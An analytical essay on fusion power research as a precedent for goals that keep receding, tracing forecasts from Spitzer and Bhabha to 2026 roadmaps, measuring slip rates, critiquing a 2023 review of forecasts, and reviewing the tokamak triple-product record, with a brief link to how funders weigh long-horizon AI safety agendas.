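# Fusion energy research as a precedent for technical goals that keep receding

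## Fusion power and the idea of a receding goal

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. Fusion power research aims to run a similar reaction in a machine on Earth and make electricity from it. Governments have funded this research since the 1950s, and private investors have recently added large sums. *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) puts the industry's fundraising since 2021 at $14.2 billion, though the technology is still unproven at commercial scale. No fusion plant has delivered electricity. The field has missed target dates for so long that "always thirty years away" is a stock joke about it, and people now often cite fusion when they doubt some other distant technical goal.

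### The reaction and the heat it needs

The best results so far all come from D-T fuel, a mix of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A deuterium nucleus has one proton and one neutron, and a tritium nucleus has one proton and two neutrons. When they fuse they form a helium nucleus, and the spare neutron flies off:

D + T → helium nucleus (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

The total is 17.6 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit for the energy of single nuclear events). This is a tiny amount of energy, but the nuclei are so small that one gram of the fuel contains enough of them to release as much energy as about 2,400 gallons of oil, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Fuel*.

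The University of Texas' *Nuclear Fusion Reactions* derives the split of energy between the two products from the conservation of momentum and energy. The products fly apart with equal and opposite momentum, so each takes a share of the energy in inverse proportion to its mass. The helium nucleus weighs about four times as much as the neutron, so the neutron leaves with four fifths of the energy. Because the neutron has no electric charge, a magnetic field cannot hold it. It passes out of the fuel and heats a surrounding layer called the blanket, and a conventional heat exchanger can then draw off the heat to make electricity. In a magnetic machine, the charged helium nucleus stays in the fuel and keeps it hot.

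The nuclei are hard to bring together because both carry positive charge and repel each other. Quantum tunnelling lets some pairs pass through the electrical barrier without the energy to climb over it, so fusion needs far less energy than the barrier's full height, as HyperPhysics' *Coulomb Barrier for Fusion* explains. The energy needed is still very high, and the reaction rate rises steeply with temperature. Physicists quote plasma temperatures in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and one keV is 11.6 million kelvin, according to the University of Texas' *Thermal Fusion of Light Nuclei*. Going from 5 to 10 keV, or from roughly 58 to 116 million degrees, makes D-T fuel of a given density react about eight times as fast.

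Fusion fuel must also reach a minimum temperature. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) retraces an argument that the engineer John Lawson made in 1955. Hot fuel loses energy as radiation, so to stay hot it needs at least as much heating from the helium nuclei that fusion produces. Both the heating and the loss grow with the square of the density, so density cancels, leaving a minimum temperature of 4.3 keV, about 50 million degrees. Physicists call this the ideal ignition temperature, where "ignition" means that fusion heating exceeds all losses. The calculation assumes perfect confinement, but real fuel also loses heat by conduction, so designers aim well above the minimum. *Nuclear fusion* (Evroux, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives a figure above 100 million degrees. *Fusion Energy*, from ITER, the international project building a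 very large fusion experiment in France, gives 150 million, ten times the temperature of the Sun's core. The Sun can sustain fusion at a lower temperature because its gravity holds an enormous mass of fuel in place for billions of years.

### Two ways to hold the fuel

No solid container can hold matter that hot. But at these temperatures electrons separate from nuclei, and the gas becomes a plasma, a mix of charged particles that magnetic fields can steer. Magnetic confinement uses such fields to contain the plasma. Its leading machine is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which external magnets supply part of the field and a current in the plasma supplies the rest. The main alternative, the stellarator, relies on external coils with a complicated twist.

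Inertial confinement crushes a small fuel capsule so fast that the fuel fuses before it flies apart, so it needs no lasting container. At the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory at Lawrence Livermore in California, the beams heat the inside of a small metal can, often gold, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays blow off the capsule's outer surface, and the recoil drives the rest inward. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), called this "hot and fast" fusion and the magnetic kind "low and slow", since the fuel in a tokamak is much less dense and burns for much longer. Budil also recalled that John Nuckolls, who proposed the laser route some sixty years ago, expected about 1,000 joules of laser energy to be enough. The first experiment to release more fusion energy than its laser delivered used two million joules.

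### What a power plant needs

A working plant has to meet five requirements, roughly in this order.

1. It needs a hot plasma: fuel at more than 100 million degrees, under control for long enough to react.
2. It needs net energy. Scientific gain, the fusion energy released divided by the heating or laser energy delivered to the fuel or target, is the figure in most headlines, but a plant must also cover all the electricity that its own equipment draws.
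3. It must make its own fuel. Deuterium is plentiful in seawater. Tritium is rare in nature and has a half-life of 12 years, so a plant has to breed it by letting its neutrons strike lithium in the blanket.
4. It needs durable walls. Neutrons at 14 MeV weaken most structural materials and make steel intensely radioactive, which complicates every repair.
5. It must sell electricity at a price that customers will pay. Cheap fuel helps less than one might think, because the cost of building and maintaining the plant is likely to dominate.

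Evroux reduces the technical challenge to three conditions: heat the fuel, get more energy out than it took to establish the reaction, and convert that energy into a useful form such as electricity. As of March 2026, only the National Ignition Facility has met the first two, and nobody has met the third.

Meeting one requirement does little to guarantee meeting the next. Wurzel and Hsu write about energy gain, but they warn against giving it too much weight and treat it as one of three equally important axes of progress. John Holdren, a Harvard professor who trained as a plasma physicist and later served as President Obama's science adviser, judges the problems beyond breakeven to be "not much easier than the breakeven problem itself" in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024). He uses "breakeven" to mean that a machine's fusion output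 could replace all the electricity it draws. Enthusiasts for rapid deployment acknowledge many of the same requirements. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026), which aims at commercial fusion by the mid-2030s, still lists fuel breeding, durable materials and plasma performance among the gaps that the field must close.

### Three tests for a receding goal

A goal is called perpetually receding here when three conditions hold at once. First, some quantity that bears on the goal, and that outsiders can check, keeps improving. Second, there is no practical payoff. Third, the forecast date moves back about as fast as time passes, so people who ask ten years apart are told the goal is roughly the same number of years away.

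Fusion passes the first two tests. The usual measure of progress, the triple product (fuel density times temperature times energy confinement time), has risen by many orders of magnitude, but no plant has delivered electricity. The third test is less clear-cut than the joke suggests, because Takeda (2023) found that researchers' expected wait grew until the 2000s and has shortened since.

Failed, late and abandoned goals resemble receding ones but differ from them. A failed goal turns out to be impossible, at least in the form people wanted. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for an elementary proof that mathematics is free of contradiction, and Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 ruled out the kind of proof he had in mind. A late goal is reached after its date slips. London's Crossrail railway missed its 2018 opening, but trains have run since 2022. When a goal is abandoned, people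 stop setting dates for it, as happened with the American supersonic airliner after Congress cut off its funding in 1971. A receding goal still has a staff, a budget, improving numbers and a new date, but so does a late goal until the day it is reached. Calling a goal receding therefore describes its record so far, not whether it will eventually be reached.

### Measuring a moving date

Two quantities make the third test precise. The forecast horizon is the number of years between the date of a forecast and its target date. The slip rate is the number of years the target date moves per calendar year.

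Suppose a laboratory announces in 2000 that its first plant will open in 2030, and in 2010 that it will open in 2035. The horizon has shrunk from 30 years to 25. The target date has slipped five years in ten, so the slip rate is 0.5. If the laboratory had kept to 2030, the slip rate would be zero. If it had named 2040, the horizon would have stayed at 30 years and the slip rate would be one, which is perpetual recession.

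If the slip rate stays constant and below one, the goal is still eventually reached, and the true wait is the horizon divided by one minus the slip rate. The invented laboratory forecasts a wait of 25 years, so at a slip rate of 0.5 it would need 50 years and would open its plant in 2060. At a slip rate of 0.9 it would need 250 years. When the slip rate is close to one, a small error in measuring it greatly changes the result, so a few scattered forecasts are not enough to estimate the wait reliably.

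The two forecasts must also be for the same milestone, and often the milestones differ slightly. Helion Energy, a fusion company near Seattle, until recently aimed to have its first power station producing electricity by 2028. Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) reports that Helion's new target is full power by the end of 2030. The date has moved, but first electricity and full power are different milestones, and one revision is not enough to show a trend.

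### Forecasting from other cases

Reference-class forecasting is the standard method for using the record of past cases to predict a new one. It goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, which separates what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what the forecaster knows about how similar cases turned out. People rely on the first kind of knowledge even when they have little of it. As a result, they underestimate how long projects will take, an error Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike happens and the weather stays good, and conditions that are each likely may still be unlikely to hold together (ten independent conditions with a 95 per cent chance each will all hold only about 60 per cent of the time). The remedy is to ask how long such projects usually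 take, an approach now better known as the outside view. The procedure has five steps: choose a reference class, find the spread of outcomes in it, make an intuitive estimate, judge how well such estimates predict results, and move the estimate toward the class average, further if predictability is low. If an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and predictability is 0.6 on a scale from zero to one, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800.

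The method suits fields with many comparable cases. In *The outside view*, Collins describes a database of major projects, built by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, that informed decisions on the Edinburgh tram and Crossrail, though both still opened years late. Choosing the class is the hard part, because a narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases. Kahneman and Tversky concede that novel products and distant dates may have no good class at all, and give the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of an essentially unique problem. As a partial solution, they suggest changing the unit, since percentage overruns are easier to compare across unlike projects than costs are. Slip rate similarly puts the delays of a fusion programme and a software programme on one scale, but it cannot make up for a lack of comparable cases.

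### Why the explanation matters

People who fund AI safety research ask about fusion because some of the agendas they might support aim for a very large benefit at an uncertain date. One is guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that seek a checkable proof that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. The specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and the world model is an explicit mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Money and researchers committed to this agenda cannot go to work with smaller but nearer benefits, and the method would be much less useful if it arrived after the systems it was meant to govern. Funders cannot tell from early technical progress whether the goal is late or receding, because such progress occurs in both cases.

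People inside the field disagree about why fusion has taken so long, and the lesson for funders depends on the reason. Gizmodo asked four of them in *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion startup, blamed scarce and erratic funding, which also drove experienced people out of the field. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory in California pointed to materials. Shutaro Takeda, who wrote the 2023 review of forecasts and co-founded a fusion engineering company, said it was difficult to make every subsystem work together. Tammy Ma, who directs Livermore's fusion institute, stressed how extreme the physical conditions are and said progress would be proportional to funding. Most of these answers are closely related to the speaker's own job, which is a reason to test each of them against the record.

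These explanations also lead to different advice. If money was the main constraint, the long delay is weak evidence against the goal itself, and a patient funder with a larger budget might have ended it. If materials and fuel were always the harder half of the problem, decades of better plasma results measured progress on the easier half, and people assessing a new agenda should ask which hard part its favourite metric leaves out. If integration is the obstacle, success with separate components should raise hopes only a little until someone has made them work together. Some critics blame the way governments organised the work, through one giant international project or an early commitment to the tokamak, and their lesson is more about how to run a research programme than how hard the problem is. Holdren's Belfer Center essay challenges the funding explanation in particular by warning that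 large sums spent too early, in expectation of quick commercial returns, could lock in technological dead ends and delay eventual success.

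## What was forecast and when

Testing these explanations starts with the dates themselves: who named them, for which milestone, and what had happened when they fell due.

### The first claims and forecasts

On 24 March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, falsely announced that his country had achieved controlled thermonuclear reactions. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, recounts that Perón also predicted the sale of energy in bottles, and cancelled the programme a year later because the results were fraudulent. The announcement prompted the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer to think about a fusion machine of his own. Within months of the announcement, the US Atomic Energy Commission approved his work on it at Princeton. According to IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), Spitzer's plan allowed four years to find out whether controlled fusion was possible and about ten to get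 a prototype power reactor running at 100 million degrees. The Model C, which Princeton eventually built for this last step, reached about one million degrees.

Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, made the best-known early forecast when he opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955. He predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Scientific American's *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago* (2005) reprints the magazine's October 1955 report, which counted the prediction among the meeting's major surprises. According to an anecdote in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, reporters at the next conference asked Bhabha how long the work would now take, and he answered "Twenty minus two".

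Bhabha argued from the progress of fission. Fewer than fifteen years after Enrico Fermi ran the first fission reactor, fission power was already on its way. According to IFP, physicists at the time were also encouraged that the first fission reactor came four years after the discovery of fission and that the hydrogen bomb took less than three years to develop. This was a kind of outside view, based on two or three recent successes in the same field, and it misled the people who used it.

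The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has argued that Bhabha was right "in some sense", since within twenty years tokamaks had confined a hot plasma that gave off neutrons. But in his next sentence, recorded in IAEA (2008), a booklet on the early conferences, Bhabha said that the discovery would solve the world's energy problem for good. A plasma that gives off a few neutrons does not do that, so the IAEA's reading is hard to accept.

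### ZETA

Britain's ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory, drove a heavy current through deuterium gas, and the current's magnetic field squeezed the gas away from the walls. In August 1957 ZETA began to give off neutrons in large numbers, as a fusing plasma would. In late January 1958 John Cockcroft, who ran British nuclear research, showed the machine to some 400 journalists. He first said that nobody had proved where the neutrons came from, but when pressed he said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from fusion. ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018) quotes the next morning's headlines, including "A Sun of our own!"

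Spitzer had already published his doubts in the same issue of *Nature* as the British results. ZETA's plasma was at about five million degrees, and theory did not allow for so much fusion at that temperature. Less than four months later, Harwell withdrew the claim. Instabilities in the plasma had produced the neutrons, and *Time* reported the laboratory's explanation that fast nuclei had probably been hitting slow ones. A few fast nuclei can produce neutrons this way in a plasma much too cool for a reactor, so the neutron count did not show how close ZETA was to useful power.

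The forecasts hardly changed. In January, according to Time's *Science Toward H Power*, Cockcroft said that fusion power could not take less than ten years and might take fifty, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess. Hansard's *Controlled Thermonuclear Reactions* records that a week after the press conference R. A. Butler, answering for the Prime Minister, told the House of Commons that Cockcroft had perhaps erred "on the side of modesty" in his estimate. In May the Prime Minister told Parliament that there had been "no recent reassessment" of the prospects, according to Hansard (1958). In September, summing up the second Geneva conference, Cockcroft agreed with ZETA's chief scientist that it might take ten years for fusion to yield as much energy as went in, and at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. The total was still twenty years or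 more, but in January that had been the estimate for fusion power itself, and now it covered only finding out whether a power station was practicable.

Not everyone at Geneva was hopeful. The IAEA booklet quotes an internal memo by the agency's deputy director general, who thought industrial fusion was "very far away", if any of the existing approaches worked at all. He gave no date, and doubters seldom do, so a list of dated forecasts makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

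### From 1968 to the official roadmaps

In February 1968, Science News reported a forecast by David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT. According to Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. That put fusion electricity between 1993 and 2003.

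Three years later Richard Post, who worked on magnetic confinement at Livermore, was much bolder. Post (1971), in *Fusion*, drew a chart with the first applications in the 1980s and commercial use fully under way by 1990. The article is more careful than its reputation suggests. Post warned that no decisive experiment had yet proved fusion feasible, called the predictions those of an optimist, and attached two conditions. Confinement physics had to progress over the next five years as the chart showed, and research budgets had to grow. Such conditions make a forecast hard to score, and a 1976 US plan has the same problem because it gave a different date for each level of spending. But Post also made a judgement about engineering that did not depend on budgets. Apart from plasma heating and radiation damage to the wall, he expected few problems that the fusion, space or fission programmes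 had not already faced, and he believed that some designs would largely avoid the heating problem and others the radiation damage.

Governments then began to set their own dates. In 1980 the US Congress set a national goal of a demonstration plant by the turn of the century. Dean (2005), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, describes the law as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort and says that budgets declined from that year. By the time of the *Report of the 1992 EPRI Fusion Panel*, prepared for the American electric utilities' research institute, the Department of Energy was aiming for a demonstration plant by about 2025 and a commercial one by about 2040. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) quotes later official dates. Europe's 2012 roadmap had a demonstration plant running by 2050, and a 2019 account of it said the 2050s. In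 2021 the US National Academies, which advise the government, called for a pilot plant by 2040.

| Made in | By | Milestone | Date named | Years ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Spitzer | Prototype reactor | About 1961 | 10 | Missed |
| 1955 | Bhabha | Controlled release of fusion energy | By 1975 | 20 | Missed, on the ordinary reading |
| 1958 | Cockcroft | Fusion power | After 1978, 2008 at the latest | 20 to 50 | Missed |
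| 1968 | Rose | Power on the grid | 1993 to 2003 | 25 to 35 | Missed |
| 1971 | Post | Full commercial use | 1990 | 19 | Missed |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant | About 2000 | 20 | Missed |
| 1992 | US Department of Energy | Demonstration plant | About 2025 | 33 | Missed |
| 2012 | European roadmap | Demonstration plant | By 2050 | 38 | Now the 2050s |
| 2021 | US National Academies | Pilot plant | 2040 | 19 | Open |

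The slip rate for the American dates depends heavily on the starting year. The target moved back 25 years in the 12 years from 1980 to 1992, a slip rate of about 2, but 15 years in the 29 years from 1992 to 2021, a rate of about 0.5. Over the whole period it moved 40 years in 41, a rate of about 1, which means the target stayed almost equally far away. The comparison is rough because the National Academies advise the government but do not set its policy, and a pilot plant is less ambitious than a demonstration plant.

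### Where the joke comes from

Gizmodo tried to trace the saying in 2026 and gave up. *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, by the word-history blogger Barry Popik, cites a 1990 issue of Business Week in which the physicist Robert Park repeated it as something people had long been saying and added that fusion now seemed to be 60 years away. Before the saying was applied to fusion, people had already called Brazil the country of the future that always will be.

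Fusion scientists themselves had remarked on the receding goal earlier. A 1986 panel discussion from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which Takeda and colleagues quote, described commercial fusion as always seeming to be "25 or 30 years away". IFP traces a 20-year version of the joke to physicists in the 1970s. The number of years varied even within 1996, when the joke appeared with 20 in the Wilson Quarterly's *On Fire for Fusion* and 50 in an engineering journal. It appeared with 40 in 2014 and 2015.

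Turchi (2022), a plasma physicist with sixty years in the field, remembers a different version in *Fusion power's future*. When the programmes were ten years old, the reactor was ten years away; when they were twenty, it was twenty years away, and so on. The dated forecasts fit this rule only in the middle of the record. American research began in 1951, so the rule gives 20 years for 1971, close to Post's 19. It fails for 1955, when the programme was four years old and Bhabha forecast 20 years, and for 2021, when it was seventy and the National Academies forecast 19. Turchi adds that engineers used to tell the same joke, with the same 30 years, about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

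### The 2023 review of forecasts

Takeda and colleagues tested the joke that fusion is always decades away. They searched three databases for phrases such as "years away", followed up references, and kept 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They recorded how many years away each publication put either a demonstration plant that sends power to the grid or a first commercial plant, then fitted lines to the numbers.

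The slope of such a line is the slip rate minus one, so it is −1 if forecasters name the right date and keep to it, and 0 if the goal recedes by a year every year. The fitted slopes are −0.25 for a demonstration plant and −0.43 for a commercial one. Their p-values are 0.21 and 0.17, so forecasts with no real trend would produce slopes at least this steep about a fifth and a sixth of the time, respectively. Researchers usually require less than one time in twenty, so neither trend is established.

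The 95 per cent uncertainty range calculated from the published figures is about −0.66 to +0.15 for the demonstration plant, which excludes accurate forecasting but not a perpetually receding date. For the commercial plant, the range is about −1.06 to +0.19, which excludes neither.

The paper also swaps the two slopes in one sentence, then gives them correctly in the next. The error matters because the slopes imply very different waits. If first power is forecast to be 17.8 years away, a steady slope of −0.25 implies a true wait of about 71 years, and −0.43 implies about 41.

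Curves fit better than straight lines, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. On the curve for a demonstration plant, the horizon is 19.3 years at the start, 28.3 ten years later, 27.8 after another ten and 17.8 at the end. Counting back from 2022, the last year of data, these horizons give target dates of about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. On this reading, the target date slipped by about 19 years in the 1990s and 10 years in the 2000s, then stayed the same for the final decade. The curve describes past forecasts and should not be extended, because it would reach zero in about 2031, nine years before the date on which the latest forecasts centre.

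Its early part also rests on very little, since only one of the 23 estimates for a demonstration plant in the table of quotations is from before 2000. That one, from a 1989 Livermore report, is in the past tense (fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away"). Whether the horizon shortens significantly depends on this estimate and the longest one, a range of 26 to 66 years from 2004. Without the 1989 estimate, a straight line through the rest has a slope of −0.57 and a p-value of about 0.02, so the shortening is significant. Without either estimate, the slope is −0.39 and the p-value is about 0.06.

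Other evidence does support the view that pessimism grew. The official American estimate of the time remaining rose from 20 years in 1980 to 33 in 1992. In 1988 Paul Thomas, a physicist at the European tokamak JET, was one of two researchers who expected the next generation of experiments to reach ignition, meaning self-sustaining reactions. Thirty years later he told *Physics World* that this optimism had been "rather thoroughly dissipated" (Windridge, 2018).

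Counting jokes as estimates is a more obvious weakness. Of the 26 estimates for a commercial plant, 11 only repeat a version of the saying, which is unsurprising because "always years" was one of the search phrases. Takeda and colleagues defend including them by arguing that writers choose which number to cite and so reveal their own view. That cannot be right in every case. One entry is a 2011 book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, yet the table lists it as an estimate of 50 years. Another is a chapter that Takeda co-wrote in 2018. The result does not depend on these 11 entries, however. Without them, the slope steepens to about −0.6 but is still not significant (p ≈ 0.23).

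The table also has smaller oddities. Dean's 2005 article appears twice, and its remark that commercial fusion is "another fifty years away" is recorded once as 50 years and once as 70. The table lists ITER's date for a burning plasma as the date for a demonstration plant, though ITER will not generate electricity. The authors say their search was not systematic and may have missed publications.

Takeda told Gizmodo that he is a co-founder and the chief strategist of Kyoto Fusioneering, but the 2023 paper gives only a university affiliation. Someone who sells fusion engineering gains if people believe that fusion is getting closer. The paper prints every quotation, so anyone can redo the calculations. Doing so weakens its conclusion but does not reverse it.

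### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newest forecasts have shorter horizons. The Department of Energy's 2026 roadmap aims for commercial fusion by the mid-2030s, about ten years away, so the official American date has moved earlier. Culham Campus' *Reaching for the stars* still gives a start-up date of around 2040 for Britain's STEP plant, the same date its backers gave in 2022. Private companies give earlier dates. In a poll of 4,000 people in Japan that Takeda described to Gizmodo, the most common answer for when fusion would first produce electricity was "within 10 years", chosen by about 27 per cent.

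The experts in the same article were less definite. Romero Talamás, the startup founder, expects that within ten years a machine will produce more energy than all its equipment consumes, which is a step short of selling power. Takeda repeated that scientists believe fusion is "only 17.8 years away", although in 2026 a forecast centred on 2040 should put it about 14 years away. Tammy Ma of Livermore was not trying to name a date, but wrote that fusion is worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five", the same range that Cockcroft gave in 1958.

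### Which version of the claim survives

Forecasts of first fusion power have ranged from about ten years away to about forty, so "always 30 years away" is not literally true, and versions of the joke have used at least four different numbers. The stricter claim that the date recedes by a year every year fits the American target between 1980 and 2021 if one compares only the first and last years, but it does not fit the period since the early 2000s, when the predicted wait has probably shortened.

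For seventy years, well-informed people have predicted dates for fusion power, usually one to four decades ahead. Every predicted date in this record that has passed was too early, as no fusion plant had delivered electricity by then.

The recent shortening of forecasts is so far only weak evidence that a fusion plant is getting closer. Forecasts have shortened before. Rose predicted a wait of 25 to 35 years in 1968, Post predicted 19 years in 1971, and both were wrong. Forecasts can shorten because a plant is getting closer or because forecasters have become more hopeful, and only the machines' measured performance can show which.

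## The case that progress was real

Fusion's defenders point to what the machines have achieved. ITER's *60 years of progress* reports that research has raised the key measures of plasma performance by a factor of 10,000 in fifty years, and that less than another factor of ten is needed to reach the performance required in the core of a power plant. If that is right, forecasters badly misjudged how much progress was needed, but the field has made most of it. Checking the claim requires working out how good a plasma has to be, then tracing the record for plasma performance up to the 1990s, when it stopped rising.

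### The ignition condition

Ignition here means that fusion heating exceeds all losses. The condition for ignition follows in four steps from setting the heating from helium nuclei (alpha particles) equal to the heat loss.

1. Let each cubic metre of plasma hold n nuclei, half of them deuterium and half tritium. The number of reactions per second is (n/2) × (n/2) × ⟨σv⟩, or n²⟨σv⟩/4. The factor ⟨σv⟩, called the reactivity, measures how readily the nuclei fuse, and it depends only on temperature.
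2. Each reaction leaves one alpha particle with energy E_α. The heating power per cubic metre is therefore n²⟨σv⟩E_α/4.
3. At temperature T, in energy units, each particle carries 3T/2 of heat on average. Every nucleus comes with one electron, so there are 2n particles and they hold 3nT between them. The energy confinement time, τ, is the time the plasma takes to leak that much energy, so the loss per second is 3nT/τ.
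4. Setting the heating equal to the loss and cancelling one n gives nτ = 12T/(⟨σv⟩E_α). Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product:

nTτ = 12T²/(⟨σv⟩E_α)

At 15 keV, about 174 million degrees, the reactivity is roughly 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, and E_α is 3,500 keV. The formula gives about 3 × 10²¹ keV s per cubic metre (the unit for every triple product below). A tokamak plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for about two seconds. This version ignores the energy the plasma radiates away. Wurzel and Hsu include that loss in their earlier paper and find a minimum requirement of 2.9 × 10²¹, at 14 keV.

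The triple product works as a single measure of progress because the required value hardly changes between about 10 and 20 keV. In that range, the reactivity grows roughly as the square of the temperature, which cancels the T² in the numerator of the formula for the required value.

People often call the condition for ignition the Lawson criterion, but in 1955 Lawson derived a different condition, the one a reactor must meet to produce useful energy. He considered a pulse in which outside heating keeps the fuel hot and all the fusion products escape without heating it. If the heating takes one unit of energy and fusion releases R units, R + 1 units come out as heat. Lawson assumed that a plant could turn a third of this heat into useful energy. The plant then produces more than the heating used only if (R + 1)/3 exceeds 1, so R must exceed 2. Because the term now covers both conditions, Wurzel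 and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, ask writers to specify which one they mean. They add that magnetic plants may never need ignition, while inertial ones probably will.

### Why the payoff comes late

A plasma that falls short of ignition can still run if outside heating makes up the difference. Alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion power, and the outside heating that the fuel absorbs equals the fusion power divided by the gain, Q. Setting the two together equal to the heat loss gives the triple product needed for any gain, as a share of the ignition value:

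share = Q/(Q + 5)

A gain of 1 requires a sixth of the ignition value, a gain of 10 requires two thirds and a gain of 20 requires four fifths. At one per cent of the ignition value, the gain is 0.05.

The best reason to think that outsiders misjudged fusion is that plasmas can improve greatly before they produce any useful electricity. A field that improved its plasmas a hundredfold, from 0.01 per cent of the ignition value to 1 per cent, would still have no electricity to sell. A later improvement of less than fivefold, from a sixth of the ignition value to four fifths, would raise the gain from 1 to 20. Anyone who judged the programme by its electricity would see decades of failure followed by sudden success, even if the physicists had improved their plasmas at a constant rate.

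Real plasmas need a higher triple product than the ideal formula gives, because they are cooler away from the centre and contain impurities that radiate energy. On Wurzel and Hsu's chart, a tokamak reaches a scientific gain of 1 at a triple product of roughly 10²¹, about twice the ideal figure.

### The record up to TFTR

ZETA, the British machine whose neutrons Harwell misinterpreted, reached a triple product of about 9 × 10¹⁴ in 1957. The Soviet T-3, whose results turned most of the field towards tokamaks, reached 2.0 × 10¹⁶ in 1969. After that the record climbed quickly. France's TFR reached 1.3 × 10¹⁸ in 1974, and two machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Alcator A and Alcator C, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁹ in 1978 and 1.2 × 10²⁰ in 1984. JET, the large European tokamak at Culham in England, reached 6.1 × 10²⁰ in 1991. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton set the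 tokamak record of 7.9 × 10²⁰, which Wurzel and Hsu date to 1996 in their text but to 17 February 1995 in their data table.

T-3 fell short of the ideal ignition value by a factor of about 145,000, and TFTR by a factor of less than four. The record rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling about every 20 months. The number of transistors on a computer chip, the usual standard for fast technical progress, doubled about every two years. ITER's claim of a 10,000-fold gain is, if anything, low for this period.

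The growth was very uneven, though. The record rose 6,000-fold in the 15 years to 1984 and less than sevenfold in the next 11, so the slowdown began a decade before the record stopped rising. Wurzel and Hsu see the same pattern in other kinds of fusion machine, which improve rapidly at first and slow down as they approach a gain of 1. They report that people commonly blame the cost of the machines, which reached $3.5 billion for the National Ignition Facility and more than $25 billion for ITER. That may be right, but a goal is also hard if each step toward it costs much more than the last, and the curve alone is not enough to tell whether cost or difficulty explains the slowdown.

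ITER instead credits Japan's JT-60 with the record for the highest triple product of any machine. *JT-60U Experimental Report No. 36* (1996), from QST, the Japanese institute responsible for the upgraded version, gives 1.5 × 10²¹ at 45 keV. Wurzel and Hsu list a 45 keV shot from the same machine and year at 5.1 × 10²⁰, a third as much. The figures differ because they use different definitions of confinement time. While a plasma is still warming up, some of the heating power goes into raising its temperature. The Japanese and European teams subtract that power before calculating how fast the plasma loses heat, which gives a longer confinement time. The TFTR team, like Lawson, did not subtract it. Wurzel and Hsu use the TFTR method for every magnetic machine so that a gain of 1 means the same thing on all of them.

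### JET's 1997 record and the long gap

On 31 October 1997 JET produced 16 MW of fusion power, at a scientific gain that is still the highest of any tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's tables, which run to 2025. Keilhacker's *JET Deuterium-Tritium Results and their Implications* (1999) gives the gain as 0.62. Other sources give up to 0.67, mainly because they use slightly different figures for the heating power. Keilhacker also gives 0.95 ± 0.17 for a similar plasma in a steady state, which nobody had produced. *High Fusion Performance from Deuterium-Tritium Plasmas in JET* (Keilhacker, Gibson and colleagues, 1998) reports that instabilities ended the record phase after about half a confinement time.

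JET did not run another high-power D-T campaign until 2021. The main reason for the gap is that hardly anyone could try for a record. EUROfusion's *JET's final fusion campaigns set a new energy record* names JET and TFTR as the only two tokamaks that had so far been able to run on D-T fuel, and TFTR closed in 1997. JET went back to deuterium, according to Physics World's *Fusion energy record smashed by Joint European Torus facility*, and its programme turned to supporting ITER. Europhysics News (2016) describes tests of ITER's mix of wall materials, along with work on radiation damage, the tritium cycle and nuclear safety. Preparation for the 2021 campaign took more than a decade, according to Weisen (2022). Newer tokamaks elsewhere were smaller or had other aims, and no tokamak except JET has reached a tenth of TFTR's triple product since 2000.

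Heat takes longer to leak out of a bigger plasma, so a large improvement on JET required either a much larger machine or much stronger magnets. ITER is the larger machine, while SPARC, a private American tokamak, uses stronger magnets. Wurzel and Hsu project results from SPARC in 2027 and from ITER in 2039.

Physicists did not, then, spend the 24 years after the 1997 record trying and failing to beat it. Still, progress was uneven. *Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain* (2021), a summary of a talk by Wurzel, describes rapid progress from the 1960s to the 1990s and less steady growth afterwards. The tokamak record on the field's preferred measure has not risen since the mid-1990s, and in 2015 official target dates were still decades away.

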